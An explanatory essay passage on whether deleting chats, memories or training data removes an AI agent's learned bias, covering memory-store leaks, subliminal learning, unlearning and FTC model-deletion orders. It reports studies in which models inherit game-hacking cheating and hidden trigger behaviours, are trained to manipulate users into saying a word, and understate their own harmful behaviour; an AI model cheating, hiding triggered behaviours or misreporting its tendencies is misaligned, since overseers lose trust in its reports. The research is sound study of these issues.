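Deleting chats and memories doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep their chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, in a form that no longer identifies them. Opting out later doesn't withdraw chats from training runs already under way, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*.

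Users may find it hard to tell how much a deletion has removed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) compares the official documentation of several assistants and finds that they offer controls over what they remember, but reveal less about where a derived memory came from or whether a deletion in one part of a product also applies in the others.

### Why the supplier still ranks last

The company deleted the March record, but the agent may have written "order bearings elsewhere" in a note in April. The developer may also have trained the model on the company's logs before the deletion, so that its weights now bias it towards other suppliers. Or the agent may have no trace of the order and have instead read complaints about the supplier on a public website in June.

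Dates can rule out the possibility that the model learned about an event in training. If the developer finished training the model in February, its weights can't contain anything about an order in March.

Otherwise, the most useful comparison is with an agent that never dealt with the supplier. It should have the same instructions, public information and memory store, minus the March order and anything that came from it. If this agent ranks the supplier equally low, a surviving note isn't the reason. But the weights still could be, because training on the logs would affect every agent that uses the new weights, including those that never placed an order. A second comparison therefore has to use a model the developer has not trained on these logs.

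Combining the two comparisons gives four versions of the agent. Suppose each version scores the supplier many times, with these average scores out of 10 (the numbers are invented):

| | Memory store after the deletion | Memory store with no dealings with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the logs | 3 | 6 |
| Model not trained on the logs | 4 | 7 |

The leftovers in the store lower the score by 3 points regardless of the model, and training on the logs lowers it by 1 point regardless of the store. So the deletion missed something in the store, and most of the problem will disappear when the company finds and removes it.

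The agent in the bottom right corner has no trace of the March order, yet it might still give the supplier 7 and similar suppliers 8. The remaining one-point gap could come from public complaints or from something the model learned about the supplier's name long before. To find out which, the company could present the same public information under an invented name. If the score stays at 7, the information is responsible.

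Scores are more informative than rankings here because a supplier's rank also depends on the other four suppliers. After the short delivery, the agent may have got the missing bearings from a rival and written a note praising how quickly they came. That note would lower the first supplier's rank without naming it, so a search for the first supplier's name would not find the note.

Unlike Boswell, an agent can start every test from the same state, so one answer cannot influence the next. The company can also create the version that never met the supplier if it has kept a copy of the earlier memory store and has access to both models.

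### Secrets that survive in summaries

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with secrets instead of suppliers. The researchers wrote 200 fictional user profiles, each with its own secret code. In one condition, the memory store contained a message with the code and a summary that repeated it, and the researchers then deleted the message. In the other, a harmless message took its place and the code never appeared. Both conditions used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its weights never changed.

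When the researchers asked for each profile's code once, the model answered correctly for 136 of the 200 profiles after the deletion and for none in the comparison condition, so the correct answers came from the deleted message, not from guessing. When they also deleted every summary based on the message and rebuilt the summaries from what remained, the model recovered no codes.

The size of the first result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers deliberately left in place summaries that copied the stored messages word for word. The experiment confirms that a model will use what a deletion misses, but it didn't measure how much real memory software misses. When the researchers did remove everything, they relied on a complete record of which messages each summary came from, and real software may not keep one.

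In another experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of each code separately, along with the rule for combining them. A search for the complete code would have found nothing, but three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues also nearly missed some of the leaks because two of the models, Mistral and Phi-3, often put the code in a part of the answer that the scoring program did not read. In one set of 104 profiles, both models scored zero, although the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's replies and 78 of Phi-3's. A low score on an agent's memory test can therefore be misleading, as can a patient's denial.

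Ohrimenko found similar problems in commercial chatbots. She asked Microsoft's Copilot to forget a fact and removed the fact from Copilot's saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact but later mentioned it again, because it was still in the chat history. In another example, a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later deletes the messages that mention the city. The chatbot's other answers still contain enough clues to work out where the user lives.

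She proposes that when the software deletes a message, it should also delete every answer the model wrote with that message in its context, every answer written with one of those answers in its context, and so on. This strict rule is safe but can delete a lot. If the first message of a long conversation stays in the context throughout, deleting it means deleting every later answer. Her system, DeLLM, deletes less because it includes only the most relevant messages in each context.

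Under this rule, if the short delivery was in the agent's context when it wrote the note praising the rival, the company would have to delete that note, even though it never mentions the first supplier.

None of these experiments tested a preference. An agent needs the exact code to repeat a secret code, but it can mark down a supplier because of a vague note such as "be careful with small firms". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also covers agents, includes some research on what agents reveal after a deletion, but notes that studies of editable memory systems had not tested for any influence that remained.

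### Preferences that training leaves in the weights

Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in July 2025, provides some of the clearest evidence that a model's weights can hold a preference without a record of its source. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, although nothing in that data mentioned them.

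*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that the preference for owls passed between models that had started from the same weights, but not between different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. The number lists apparently contain patterns that only a very similar model picks up.

Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. They trained student models on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that loved a particular animal, then asked 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4%, but only if the questions came with the same opening instruction as the training data ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). With no opening instruction, it mentioned them in about 13%.

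The result also depended on the training method. LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The preference was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. Nief and colleagues therefore regard subliminal learning as an unreliable way for a trait to spread.

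Even if they are right, their finding about instructions matters for the supplier, because a company might test its agent with an opening instruction different from the one the agent gets at work, see no bias, and wrongly conclude that the weights contain none. Similarly, babies trained to kick under a mobile seemed to have forgotten when researchers changed the surroundings.

Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student in this way. They made a teacher cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat tried it in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists alone did not cause the increase.

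In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when the request contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. A developer who tested the student without women's names would have found nothing unusual.

These results suggest a problem for companies that train a new agent on an old one's work. Even if a company removes every mention of the supplier from the old agent's logs, a new agent based on the same model and trained on those logs might still pick up the old agent's bias. But the teachers in these experiments had strong, general traits, and none of the experiments tested a dislike of one supplier after one bad order. Such a dislike would be much weaker, so it may well not pass on at all.

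Researchers may eventually be able to look for such a bias directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying a student model's acquired trait from the changes in its weights, without seeing the training data. This would help if the company had deleted the logs.

### Whether unlearning removes anything

If the bias is in the weights, the surest way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch without the March order. This is expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that are meant to remove the effect of particular training data.

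*Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely. By its definition, unlearning succeeds only if the result is approximately the same as a model that never had the data. If being cheated taught the agent to check deliveries more carefully, unlearning the order would make it less careful. A company that wants to remove the bias but keep the caution needs a different method, and shouldn't call the result unlearning.

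Many unlearning methods seem to hide information without removing it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several on facts that models had learned in their original training. Afterwards the models seemed to have lost the facts, but an attack designed to recover hidden information restored at least 88% of their earlier accuracy for every method that had left the model good at other tasks.

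Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found a similar problem in models that classify images. They tested 12 major unlearning methods and, for most of them, could restore much of the supposedly unlearned information. The methods had mainly changed the last step, in which the model chooses a label, and left the information intact at earlier stages. A test that checks only a model's answers can't detect the remaining information.

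These results concern facts and image categories, and a preference might be easier or harder to remove. But a suppressed bias could return when a developer trains the model for another purpose, much as a few unexpected shocks brought back a fear that had seemed to fade. The company should repeat its test of the supplier after each round of training.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

The manager might ask the agent why it ranks the supplier last. If the agent cites a note in its memory store, she can read the note. If the bias is in the weights, the agent has no note to cite, but it may be able to describe the bias.

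In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. For example, they trained a model to prefer risky bets to safe ones, without ever describing this as risk-seeking. When asked about its attitude to risk without being shown any of the bets, the model described itself as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that a model trained on insecure computer code could say that the code it wrote was insecure.

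Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on openly available models, making only very small changes to the weights. The models correctly described their trained behaviour in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code. In the third experiment, models trained to trick people into saying a particular word described this correctly in 66% of answers for one word and 56% for another.

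The researchers did not report how often untrained models gave the same answers, but another of their tests gives a rough idea. When they applied the change learned from risky bets to questions about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as correct descriptions.

These answers may not require much self-knowledge. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a model that now favours risk can answer it by expressing that preference. Johnson's patients could likewise say which man they liked better without knowing why. Our agent might correctly say that it considers the supplier unreliable, but this wouldn't show whether the March order was the reason.

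Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar reached a much less favourable conclusion about models without such training. They asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give in to a user who insisted that a correct answer was false, then compared the predictions with what the models actually did.

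The correlation between models' answers about themselves and their behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was about as high (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. Asking a model about itself therefore seems to reveal mainly what it has learned about AI systems as a group.

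When asked about harmful behaviour, the models also gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Because of this bias, an agent that has become unfair to one supplier may deny it.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had acted before training. This result may reconcile the two studies, since *Looking Inward* also relied on training.

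These studies tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. Explaining it correctly is probably harder, and an agent may give a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did, as people did when they explained choices they had never made. Listing an agent's sources helps only a little. ChatGPT can show which past chats or memories contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

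The manager can test a stated reason by changing the facts behind it. If the agent says that the supplier delivers late, she can give it an altered delivery record in which this supplier is the fastest of the five. If the score doesn't change, late delivery was not an important reason for the score.

### Promises of erasure and orders to delete models

A company that says it has "erased" a customer's data may mean only that it has deleted the original messages. The experiments on memory stores show that an agent can still reveal the contents of deleted messages. It would be more useful for the company to say whether it also deleted the notes and summaries made from those messages, and whether it had already trained a model on them.

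Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the models too. The best-known examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from data illegally collected from Facebook users (Mintz, 2024). In January 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo app company, 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" data the company had obtained illegally.

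According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the Everalbum order covered facial recognition technology that the company had improved using photos it obtained improperly. They quote a statement that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from such data. Deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with most of what it had gained from them.

By the time of its 2023 settlements with Amazon, the FTC had used the remedy in five cases, according to CyberScoop. One of the settlements required Ring, Amazon's security camera company, to delete algorithms based on videos it had unlawfully reviewed. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other authorities and private litigants have since started asking for model deletion, including in cases that don't involve unlawfully collected data.

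The FTC may now use the remedy less. In spring 2026, Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quoted FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he added that all options remained available.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, criticises model deletion but acknowledges that it deters companies from misusing data and helps to stop ongoing harm. Research on unlearning adds another reason for deletion. A regulator that accepts unlearning has to trust a test that may not detect suppressed information, but no such test is needed if the company deletes every copy of the model.

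Deleting the model is a much better remedy for a facial recognition model built largely from unlawfully held photographs than for a general language model in which one company's messages are a tiny part of the training data. Deleting the general model would also destroy everything it had learned from lawful sources. A regulator could instead require the developer to leave the messages out of its next model and run the supplier test on the current one.

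Some of a model's traits may also survive its deletion if a developer has already trained a second model on its output. The wording of the Everalbum order could arguably cover the second model, since it also comes partly from the illegal data, but somebody would first have to know it exists.

### How agents differ from patients

Boswell's preferences affected only his own choices, but thousands of copies of an AI agent can run on the same weights at once. If training has made those weights unfavourable to a supplier, every copy will tend to rank it low. A patient who believes a slander about a man can only avoid him, but if a model has learned a slander about a supplier in training, that supplier could lose orders from every business that uses the model.

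This also makes a surviving disposition much weaker evidence about identity. If an experience remains part of anyone who has the disposition it left, the March order would be part of every copy, even one that another business started using in May and that has never bought a bearing. The imaginary duplicate of Boswell raised the same problem, but for AI agents the situation is ordinary.

A memory store raises the opposite problem, because the company can move it to a different model. The new model would then act on the note about bearings, although it shares no weights with the agent that placed the order. The agent could be the store, the weights or both together, and each choice gives a different answer about who was cheated. In practice the company doesn't need to decide, since the low ranking will harm the supplier in any case.

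Outside records can often show what happened. The company may still have the invoice, the bank payment and emails from the warehouse after deleting the agent's record, whereas Boswell's carers could explain one of his dislikes only if somebody had noticed how it began. If a warehouse error turns out to have caused the short delivery, staff can add a correction to the supplier's entry, and the software can show that correction to the agent before every ranking.

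Finally, the film patients reported feeling sad, and their human brains had worked normally before their injuries. An agent's low ranking of a supplier is not comparable evidence of feeling, because a spreadsheet could produce the same ranking by applying the updating rule to each delivery.

An agent's description of its feelings is little evidence that it has them. In one test question in Bozoukov's third experiment, the researchers told the model that the user had said the word "ring" and asked how it felt. They asked because an answer such as "happy" would suggest that the model had been trained to get people to say the word. That answer would not show that the model felt happy, since a model that has learned from human writing can connect success with happiness whether or not it feels anything.
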